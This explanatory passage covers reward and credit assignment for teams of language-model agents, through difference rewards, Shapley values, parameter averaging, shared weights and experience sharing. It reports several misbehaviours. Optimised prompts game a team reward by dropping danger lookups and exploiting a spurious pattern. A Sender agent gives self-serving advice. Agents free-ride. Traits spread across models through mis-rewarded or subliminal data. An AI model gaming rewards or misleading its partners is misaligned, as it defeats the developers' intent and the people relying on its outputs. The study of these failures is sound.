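A difference reward is the team's result with an agent minus its result without that agent. If a team scores 90, but would score 60 without its designer, 60 without its tester and 0 without its coder, their rewards are 30, 30 and 90. The score without the designer doesn't depend on the designer's work, so any improvement the designer makes raises its reward and the team's result by the same amount. The three rewards total 150, more than the team's 90, which matters only if the developer pays outside firms. *Counterfactual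 Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies this method to teams of language models, so that an agent that contributes little no longer gets the same signal as its partner.

Shapley values divide the team's result among the agents in shares that add up to the whole. Each agent's share is the average amount it adds when it joins the team, taken over every order in which the agents could join.

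| Order of joining | Designer adds | Coder adds | Tester adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, coder, tester | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Designer, tester, coder | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Coder, designer, tester | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Coder, tester, designer | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tester, designer, coder | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Tester, coder, designer | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Average | 15 | 60 | 15 |

These fair-looking shares bring back Holmstrom's problem with teams that divide up exactly what they produce. Suppose another round of design would add 6 points to the chance of acceptance, but only if the coder is present. The designer's difference reward would rise by 6, but its Shapley value would rise by only 3, because the coder hasn't yet joined in half of the orders. If the extra round has a computing penalty of 4 points, the designer will do it under the difference reward but not under the Shapley value. A developer that trains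 its own agents can scale the shares up, as He and colleagues do, but no single multiplier is right for every kind of work.

A counterfactual baseline keeps the agent in the team and compares its message with others it might have sent. Suppose the designer writes a careful design half the time, with a 90% chance of acceptance, and a vague one the other half, with a 70% chance. The baseline is the average, 80%, so a careful design scores +10 and a vague one −10. The designer gets credit for the quality of its work but not for being on the team. This suits training, which involves selecting among possible messages.

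### What a link does to each method

All three methods depend on estimating what would have happened otherwise, which is harder when agents are linked. For example, if the developer calculates the designer's difference reward by deleting the design from the project's records but keeping the code, the program still works and the reward is zero, even though the code is good because of the design.

The developer could instead run the coder again without a design, giving it an empty file, which it may never have seen in training. If the coder writes its own design, the chance of acceptance might be 60%, and the designer gets credit of 30. If the empty file makes the coder perform badly, the chance might be 20%, and the designer gets credit of 70 for the same work.

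Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, prove that removing an agent's message shifts what later agents read in this way, and that more data doesn't remove the resulting error. The error is the same for every message the agent could have sent. In the example, if the coder copes, a careful design earns 30 and a vague one 10. If it doesn't, they earn 70 and 50. The careful design is 20 points ahead either way, so the method ranks designs correctly but can't reliably compare the designer with the tester.

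Shapley values make this harder, because the developer needs a result for every possible subset of the team. Three agents have 8 subsets and ten have 1,024, and many of them put agents in situations that never occur in real work, such as testing code that nobody wrote. He et al. avoid running the subsets by pooling only the reports that each agent has already made. Pooling alone gives agents no credit for helping each other, so when an agent's report cites another agent's message, half of any positive credit passes to that other agent. If a report worth 0.2 builds on one other agent's post, each of the two gets 0.1. Agents that find the same contradiction split the credit, which removes the reward for copying.

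Counterfactual baselines avoid empty files, but the developer still has to know how the coder would have responded to a different design. Usually a second model, called a critic, predicts the result. Chen and colleagues instead run the alternatives:

1. Record everything that the agents read and write.
2. Go back to the moment before the designer wrote its message, and have it write several alternatives.
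3. Let the coder and the tester finish the project several times from each alternative.
4. Score each design by its average result minus the average for the other designs.

This counts all the design's effects further along the chain, much as outward influence does in the economic models. It leaves out how the coder would change with further training.

With four runs per alternative, the method's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from a separate set of 16 runs, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. Chen and colleagues then used the method to train a two-agent team on mathematics problems. The team reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives both agents the same score and 69.3% for one that uses a critic.

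The method is less useful in long chains. When Chen and colleagues split their data in half and used each half to rank the first agent's messages, the two rankings correlated at 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.16 in a chain of three and 0.01 in a chain of ten. Noise only doubled between the shortest chain and the longest, but the real differences between messages shrank by about 96%. In a chain of ten, the choice of first message hardly affected the result, so there was almost no credit to assign. The method also fails if agents depend on something the developer can't reset, such as a live website.

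Developers may not always need to assign credit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one shared score and lets the agents learn their own roles. It also notes that, in older work on the game StarCraft, agents trained only on a team reward did as well as those trained with more elaborate credit methods. But *COSAC* (2026) tested a credit method under three rewards: the share of agents that were right, agreement on the right answer, and a blend of the two. The method outperformed its rivals under all three, and its lead was largest when only agreement counted. This is consistent with credit assignment mattering most when rewards depend on the group, though the test used only ten questions.

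### Rewarding the message

If agents mainly help one another by passing on information, the developer can reward that information directly. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) measures how much a message raises its readers' probability of choosing the right option. Suppose only agent 1 knows a product's safety rating, and sharing it raises that probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for both agent 2 and agent 3. Each doubling is worth one bit, so the message is worth two bits in total. As with rewards for reuse, an agent with more links earns more for the same fact. An invented rating earns nothing, even if it moves readers towards the right option. Agents can also earn a reward for asking for a missing fact.

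He and colleagues obtained a similar effect without scoring the team's result. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model mainly on those of its own messages that included all the private facts an agent held. The model's accuracy when deciding alone with every fact stayed at 93%. But on decisions that the agents could make alone, the group's accuracy when the facts were split among them rose by 18 percentage points.

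A reward for results alone can teach agents to bypass a link. In Malenfant's game, where agents can pay to look up a danger that threatens their partner, a program rewrote the prompts of the model Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the overall score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, but agents went from looking up a danger 51% of the time they could to 0.3%. The rewritten prompts relied on the most attractive option always being the dangerous one. When Malenfant made danger unrelated to attractiveness, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed the pattern, it fell to zero.

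Malenfant's remedy is to replay each situation in several versions that look identical but hide different dangers. An agent earns credit for looking up the danger only if doing so improves the result in every version. Prompts selected this way kept agents looking up the danger when the pattern changed. A developer who wants a link to remain useful under new conditions may therefore have to reward agents for using it as well as for the result.

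### Agents that set a price for information

So far the developer has decided what information is worth. In Sreenivas and Larson's *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), a learning agent decides. A Sender that can't move sees a whole 10-by-10 grid and advises a Receiver, which can move but sees only nearby squares. The Receiver wants apples, while the Sender may want apples, diamonds or some mixture. The Sender announces how often it will give the advice that is best for the Receiver, and otherwise gives the advice that is best for itself.

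Without payments, the Sender only needs to be honest often enough to keep the Receiver listening. If the Receiver would earn 20 alone, 50 with honest advice and 10 with selfish advice, honest advice a quarter of the time is enough, because the Receiver then averages 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20, the same as it would earn alone.

In the second version, the Sender can also demand a share of the Receiver's reward, which gives the Sender a reason to be more honest. If honest advice would raise the Receiver's reward by 40 and lower the Sender's own reward by 20, the Sender does better by being honest once its share exceeds one half. The table shows average rewards when the Receiver could see only about a tenth of the grid.

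| What the Sender wants | Free advice: Receiver | Free advice: Sender | Priced advice: Receiver | Priced advice: Sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 53.7 | 53.7 | 6.3 | 78.5 |
| Apples and diamonds equally | 33.2 | 49.5 | 5.5 | 69.3 |
| Diamonds | −6.3 | 47.7 | −3.4 | 34.8 |

A Receiver with no advice earned −20.8, so it was still better off buying advice. But when the Sender's and Receiver's interests were reasonably close, the Sender charged at least 80% of the Receiver's reward. The price fell to about 60% when the Receiver could see about half the grid.

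Pricing lowered the two agents' combined reward in all twelve combinations of interests and visibility that Sreenivas and Larson tested. When both wanted apples, the total fell from 107.4 to 84.8. A payment only moves reward from one agent to the other, so the loss must come from worse play, probably because the Receiver sometimes refused an offer and searched alone. When the Sender wanted only diamonds and the Receiver saw little, pricing reduced even the Sender's reward.

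Payments sometimes improved the advice. When the Sender wanted only diamonds and the Receiver could see half the grid, the Receiver collected 63 apples when advice had a price and 57 when it was free. A developer that buys information from an outside firm could use a similar payment to encourage honesty, though it would do well to cap the price. A developer that trains both agents can score each on their joint result, so that neither has a reason to sell what it knows.

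### What a direct test would need

None of these studies varies both the network and the reward scheme, which an experiment would have to do to test the economic theory directly. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere. Of these studies, *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) comes closest. Its eight language-model agents started in different kinds of network and received three types of instructions, intended to bring out individual and collective motives. But the network changed as they played, and telling an agent what to care about isn't the same as rewarding it.

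Other experiments vary either the links between agents or their rewards, but not both. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) put 16 agents on eight networks, but told every agent to maximise its own payoff. Malenfant varied the cost of helping and each agent's share of the team reward, but always linked the agents in a ring. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) compared four reward structures for agents that had to reach goals without colliding, and the best one shared rewards among the agents still active.

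Varying only one side can't show whether links change which rewards are best. Suppose a designer's effort makes a coder's work easier, but the coder has no effect on the designer. The next table uses the cost model from the earlier sections, with λ = 0.3 and a developer that trains its own agents and pays for their computing. The coder's reward rate is fixed at 1.

| | Designer's reward rate is 1 | Designer's reward rate is 1.43 |
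|---|---|---|
| Coder can't read the design | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Coder can read the design | 1.35 | 1.43 |

The higher rate is best when the link is open and harmful when it is closed. This prediction concerns all four combinations of layout and reward, but an experiment that changes only the layout or only the reward compares just two of them. The difference between the rewards is much smaller than the difference between the layouts, so a test would need many training runs for each combination, with the task and the token budget held constant.

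## What happens to rewards when agents share gradients, weights or experience?

Exchanging files and messages doesn't change the agents' weights. When agents share gradients, weights or experience, a reward for one agent can also change the others, and how much depends on exactly what they share.

In a small game that illustrates the differences, four agents each decide whether to add a tool to a common library. An agent that adds one receives a computing penalty of 1, and every agent, including the contributor, gains 0.5 from each tool. If all four contribute, each gains 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1. But contributing changes an agent's own reward by 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so an agent that trains separately on that reward learns to stop contributing.

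### Averaged value estimates

In networked reinforcement learning, agents keep their own rewards and their own policies (the rules by which they choose actions), but pool their estimates of what actions are worth. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, worked out such a method for systems like sensor networks, which may have no central computer to collect everyone's rewards. At each step, every agent does three things:

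1. It adjusts its value estimate to fit the reward it has just received, which no other agent sees.
2. It sends the estimate's parameters to its neighbours, and replaces its own with a weighted average of theirs and its own.
3. It uses its estimate to judge whether its latest action was better than its usual choice, and adjusts its policy accordingly.

Through the averaging, agents learn about rewards they never see directly. Suppose the designer, coder and tester are linked in a line and value some action at 90, 0 and 0, because only the designer's reward depends on it. Under one common rule, each agent gives a linked agent's estimate a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + the larger of the two agents' link counts), which is ⅓ here, and gives its own estimate the remaining weight. The estimates become 60, 30 and 0 after one exchange, 50, 30 and 10 after two, and eventually 30 each.

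Zhang and colleagues prove that, when the agents' estimates are linear, every estimate converges to the value of the network's average reward. Each agent therefore pursues that average. In the library game, one contribution changes the average reward by (4 × 0.5 − 1) ÷ 4 = +0.25, so the agents learn to contribute. Averaging divides the cost of work as well as the gain, unlike the profit shares of Holmstrom's partners, so any work that is worthwhile for the group is worthwhile for the agent.

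How a developer divides a fixed total reward has little effect on such agents. If the developer gives 90 for an accepted program, the average is 30 whether the designer gets all of it or the three agents get 30 each. A developer who wants more testing has to raise the total reward for results that need it, because moving reward from the designer to the tester won't work. The division can still matter early in training, before the estimates have spread, and the proof doesn't cover large neural networks. The proof also requires balanced averaging, which means that the weights each agent gives out add up to 1, and the weights it receives add up to 1 on average.

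### Averaged parameters

Agents can also average the parameters that determine their behaviour. *A general framework for decentralized optimization with first-order methods* (Xin, Pu and colleagues, 2020) describes machines that hold private data, such as medical images, and can't share it. Each machine trains its own copy of a model on its own data and sends only the parameters to its neighbours.

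Suppose three agents do this with the following weights.

| | Agent 1's parameters | Agent 2's parameters | Agent 3's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's new average | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2's new average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent 3's new average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

*On the Distributed Optimization over Directed Networks* (2015) explains that rows that add up to 1 bring the agents into agreement, while columns that add up to 1 make every agent's gradient count equally. The agents here will agree, but on parameters that favour agent 1, because the columns add up to 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6.

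To find out by how much, let xᵢ be agent i's parameters and gᵢ its full gradient, which is the direction in which a change by all the agents together would raise agent i's reward fastest. With a step size of α, each agent's update is

xᵢ ← wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + wᵢ₃x₃ + αgᵢ

where the w's are the entries in agent i's row. We now look for influences π₁, π₂ and π₃ for which the average π₁x₁ + π₂x₂ + π₃x₃ stays the same when the agents mix their parameters. Each agent's influence must equal the sum of its column's entries, weighted by the influence of the agents that use them:

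π₁ = 0.8π₁ + 0.5π₂ + 0.5π₃  
π₂ = 0.1π₁ + 0.5π₂  
π₃ = 0.1π₁ + 0.5π₃

The second and third equations give π₂ = π₃ = 0.2π₁. Since the influences add up to 1, they are 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7. Mixing leaves this weighted average alone, so only the gradients move it:

average ← average + α(5/7 × g₁ + 1/7 × g₂ + 1/7 × g₃)

As the agents come to agree, they all move towards maximising 5/7 of agent 1's reward plus 1/7 of each of the others'. Agent 1's reward counts five times as much as agent 2's or agent 3's. The column sums gave a ratio of only three because they cover a single round of mixing. Over two rounds the ratio is 4.25, and it approaches five as the rounds continue. An agent's influence includes indirect paths, as centrality does in the economic models.

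Suppose the parameters control the length of the agents' messages. Agent 1's reward is highest at 100 words and the others' at 800, and each agent's reward falls with the square of the distance from its best length. Balanced averaging would lead to 567 words, but these weights lead to 300.

Such imbalances can arise without anyone choosing them. *Achieving Linear Speedup and Near-Optimal Complexity for Decentralized Optimization over Row-stochastic Networks* (2025) describes a rule in which each agent gives equal weight to itself and to every agent it hears from. With two-way links, this makes an agent's influence proportional to one plus its number of links. In the line of designer, coder and tester, the coder's reward counts 1.5 times as much as the designer's or the tester's. If a hub is linked to ten agents that have no other links, the hub's reward counts 5.5 times as much as each of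 theirs.

### Correcting for influence

The standard correction, which *Non-Coherent Over-the-Air Distributed Consensus* (2026) uses, is to divide each agent's gradient by that agent's influence. Dividing by three times the influence keeps the overall step the same size. Agent 1's gradient is then multiplied by 0.47, and the other two by 2.33. The weighted average now moves by α(g₁ + g₂ + g₃) ÷ 3, so all three rewards count equally.

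With plain gradient training, the developer can achieve the same thing by multiplying the agents' rewards by these numbers. This doesn't work with GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the multiplication, but the developer can adjust the step sizes instead. *Exact Diffusion for Distributed Optimization and Learning* (2017) sets each agent's step size in proportion to the weight its objective should have, divided by the agent's influence.

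A developer may want some agents to count more than others. *On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks* (2013) points out that, in the well-behaved problems it studies, changing how much influence each agent has changes the compromise they reach. No agent can do better under any of these compromises without another doing worse, so the developer has to choose among them. *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to give some agents more weight. The developer can scale those agents' objectives and average evenly, or leave the objectives alone and average unevenly. Both lead to the same weighted goal, but uneven averaging can get there faster, especially if agents with more weight also have proportionally more links. A developer who does both by accident will give those agents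 too much weight, since an agent with five times the reward and five times the influence counts 25 times as much.

None of this matters if every agent's reward is the same joint result, because a weighted average of identical goals is still that goal. With separate rewards, moving one point of reward from agent 2 to agent 1 makes that point count five times as much, whereas the same move between agents that average value estimates would change almost nothing.

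### Shared weights with separate credit

Copies of one model have a single set of weights, so they have no parameters to average. Sharing weights may not end free-riding, because the usual training method doesn't account for the fact that when one copy learns to slack, all the others do too. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that share weights while each earns its own reward. It proves that the usual update is, on average, the one that would improve a randomly chosen agent's reward if all the others kept behaving as before, even though the update changes their behavior too.

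In the library game, let p be the probability that a copy contributes. Copy 1's expected reward is

0.5(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) − p₁

If copy 1 gets credit only for its own reward, the update is based on changing p₁ alone. The slope is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the update lowers p₁. But p₁ to p₄ are the same number, p, so each copy's reward is 2p − p = p, which has a slope of +1. Lowering p by 0.1 therefore reduces each copy's reward by 0.1, although the slope for p₁ alone predicts a gain of 0.05. Training continues until no copy contributes and each earns 0, instead of the 1 it would earn if all contributed.

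The developer can correct this by scoring every copy on the sum of all four rewards. One copy's contribution then changes its score by 4 × 0.5 − 1 = +1, which matches the full gradient. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) proves a related result for symmetric games, where its self-play gradient is equivalent to that of self-play with shared rewards.

| What the agents share | Whose reward an update counts | Who changes, as far as the update assumes | Slope |
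|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent's own | That agent | −0.5 |
| Value estimates | The average | That agent | +0.25 |
| Averaged parameters, full gradients | Every agent's, weighted by influence | All agents | +1 |
| One set of weights, own-reward credit | The agent's own | That agent | −0.5 |
| One set of weights, full gradient | Every agent's | All agents | +1 |

Sharing weights therefore does not by itself reduce free-riding. Suppose contributing costs a copy 1 and gives each of the n copies b. Copies credited only with their own rewards learn to stop contributing whenever b is below 1, although contributing benefits the group whenever b is above 1/n. The range of b in which free-riding hurts the group widens as copies are added, from 0.25 to 1 with four copies to 0.01 to 1 with 100.

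### How much of the reward to share

Full sharing isn't always necessary. Suppose each copy's score is its own reward plus ρ times the sum of the other copies' rewards. In the library game, the slope becomes −0.5 + 3 × 0.5ρ, which is positive when ρ exceeds ⅓.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of partial sharing in nine simulated games in *SocialJax*. In Clean Up, agents earn rewards for picking apples, but apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. In Harvest: Open, apples grow back only if agents leave enough of them. In Gift Refinement, agents can give away tokens, which makes the tokens more valuable. In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone or work together to mine gold, which is more valuable. The table shows average returns for different values of ρ.

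| Game | 0 (own reward) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (common reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |

In Clean Up, agents with individual rewards didn't keep the river clean enough for apples to grow. A common reward fixed that, but a half-shared reward did almost twice as well as the common one. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of credit assignment under a common reward. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 340 at the best setting, so the exact optimum is uncertain. In Gift Refinement, any step away from a common reward hurt performance.

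In the runs behind the study's main training curves, agents shared one network, and those with individual rewards often did worse than those with a common reward. This matches the calculation for the library game. The study doesn't restate whether agents shared weights for the results in the table.

Language models trained on their own rewards also drift towards selfish play. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train several open models in three two-player games: a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels, a game about dividing hats, books and balls, and a game about dividing coins in which players could exchange messages. The models started out inclined to cooperate, but in all three games their rewards settled at the level of greedy play. The training formula updates each player's policy separately,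 so the result shows the effect of training each player on its own reward, whether or not the players share weights.

Piche and colleagues also define a version that scores each player on the sum of the players' rewards. That suits a developer whose agents only meet each other. Other people's agents can exploit an agent that always cooperates. In the study, greedy agents learned to exploit OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which cooperated too readily at its low reasoning setting. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to each action's training score. The term is the other player's gain from that action multiplied by how well the agent has done recently. Agents learn to help their partner when they have been doing well and to withhold help when they have been doing badly. Agents trained this way cooperated with each other, and greedy opponents that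 trained against them couldn't exploit them.

### Borrowed experience

Agents with separate weights and rewards can still learn from one another by training on each other's attempts. In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) combined the gradients of different agents in games where rewards were rare. The agents learned in fewer steps and received more reward, and in some of the harder games only agents that shared experience learned the task.

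In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea with eight copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. Each copy trained its own weights for 2,000 rounds on problems in logic, arithmetic and similar subjects. In every round, it learned from eight questions with eight answers to each. Some of these were its own, and the rest came from what the other models had shared. The last column of the table is calculated from the experiment's design and doesn't account for any uninformative answers the models discarded.

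| Own questions | Borrowed questions | Total reward during training | Average number of times models borrowed each shared question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 | 3 |

An even mix nearly doubled the total reward. It also took less computation to generate answers, because each model produced only half as many as it would have without sharing. With six borrowed questions out of eight, the models learned quickly but kept forgetting. Amico and colleagues suggest this happened because good models picked up the answers of worse ones, and because the pool got worse as every model took a lot from it and put little in.

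Sharing may not account for all of the improvement. The models that borrowed first discarded groups of answers that gave no training signal, which can be a large part of GRPO training, while the models that didn't borrow had to use everything they generated. A fairer comparison would also let a model working alone generate extra questions and discard the useless ones.

In early experiments, the models received a small reward for presenting answers in the right format. The team soon dropped it because sharing spread knowledge of the format through the group almost at once. A developer whose agents share experience may therefore need fewer rewards for basic habits, since only one agent has to discover them.

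The even mix of borrowing and generating worked partly because the experimenters imposed it. If outside firms ran the models, each would save computing by borrowing more and generating less, much as agents free-ride on one another's searches.

Borrowing is harder when the models differ. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, trained two Qwen models together on mathematics problems, one a specialist with 1.5 billion parameters and the other a general model with 1.7 billion. They compared three levels of sharing:

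- Each model trains on all of the other's answers as well as its own. This helped the stronger model for part of the training but held back the weaker one, and average accuracy fell below that of separate training.
- Each model trains only on its own answers, but the other model's rewards also enter the average against which training compares them. This was about as good as separate training or slightly better.
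- A model receives one of the other's correct answers only if all of its own attempts at that problem were wrong. This gave the best average accuracy and reached the final accuracy of separate training noticeably earlier.

The first method has trouble because a model learns poorly from answers it would almost never have written itself. The copies in *Sharing is Caring* started from the same weights, which may be why they could borrow so much more. The third method changes training only on problems where all of a model's own answers are wrong, adding information where GRPO has none. Each result comes from one training run per method, so small differences between the methods mean little.

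### Paying for data and gradients

In federated learning, many participants train a common model on their own data, and a server combines their updates. Liu, Kong and colleagues note that the server can weight the updates in any way. A common choice is to weight participants by how much data they have. If three firms hold 100 examples each but one reports 500, the weights become 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7, as in the earlier averaging example. A firm whose customers differ from the others' can therefore gain by exaggerating, even if the developer pays nothing for data.

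Honest firms may contribute too little, because they can use the model either way. Suppose a model trained on N examples makes errors that cost each of three firms 900/N, and preparing an example costs 1. A firm working alone would prepare examples until the next one saved it only 1, which happens at 30 examples. If the three firms pool their data, each still stops when the next example saves it only 1, which now happens when their combined total is 30. The joint model is therefore no better than one each firm could have built alone, although each firm supplies only ten examples.

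The three firms together do best with about 52 examples. At that point, one more example saves them 1 in total but saves the firm that supplies it only ⅓, so the developer should pay that firm the remaining ⅔ per example. The developer can recover this expense by charging each firm a fixed fee of about 11.5, regardless of how much the firm contributes. Each firm's total cost then falls from 40 to about 35.

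Paying per example has the same defect as paying per test in the software project, because firms can supply copies or useless data. Paying by gradient size is no better, because a firm can multiply its gradient by ten without contributing anything more. The developer could instead pay for how much an update improves the model's results on test data that the participants don't have. But the same data is worth less when the model has already been trained on a lot of data. In the example, ten examples save each firm 45 if they raise the total from 10 to 20, but only 4.5 if they raise it from 40 to 50. A firm that joins early would earn ten times as much for equally good data, so the developer also needs one of the credit assignment methods from the preceding section.

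### How one bad reward spreads

Suppose the developer mistakenly gives the designer a point for every joke in its documents. If the agents train separately, only the designer learns to joke. If they average value estimates, the coder and tester learn to help the designer joke, because that raises the average reward, but they gain nothing from jokes of their own. If they average parameters, all three learn to joke. With this kind of averaging, a mistake that affects agent 1 in the earlier example does five times as much damage as the same mistake affecting agent 2. Copies that share one set of weights might learn to joke only in the designer's role, but training doesn't guarantee this.

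OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company unknowingly gave especially high rewards to metaphors about creatures when it trained an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Goblins then began to appear in other answers, and the habit grew from one generation of models to the next. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The other third of the mentions came from responses outside that personality, though some of those would have occurred anyway.

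The habit spread through a feedback loop. Training rewarded answers that happened to contain goblins, some of those answers became training data, and models trained on them mentioned goblins more often in every setting. Removing the reward alone would have left the data in place, so besides retiring the personality, OpenAI filtered words for such creatures out of its training data.

Filtering works only if the trait is visible in the data. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from another model's data even when the trait isn't visible there, and called this subliminal learning. In their experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they trained a second model on the numbers, which never mentioned cats, it sometimes named cats as its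 favourite animal. They found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Other researchers have since found it in a Gemma model.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. If so, developers who train all the weights may face less risk. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open models and can't establish what happened in the GPT models. Until that is known, a developer who finds a mistake in one agent's reward has reason to stop training other agents on anything the first agent wrote under that reward, including work that looks harmless.
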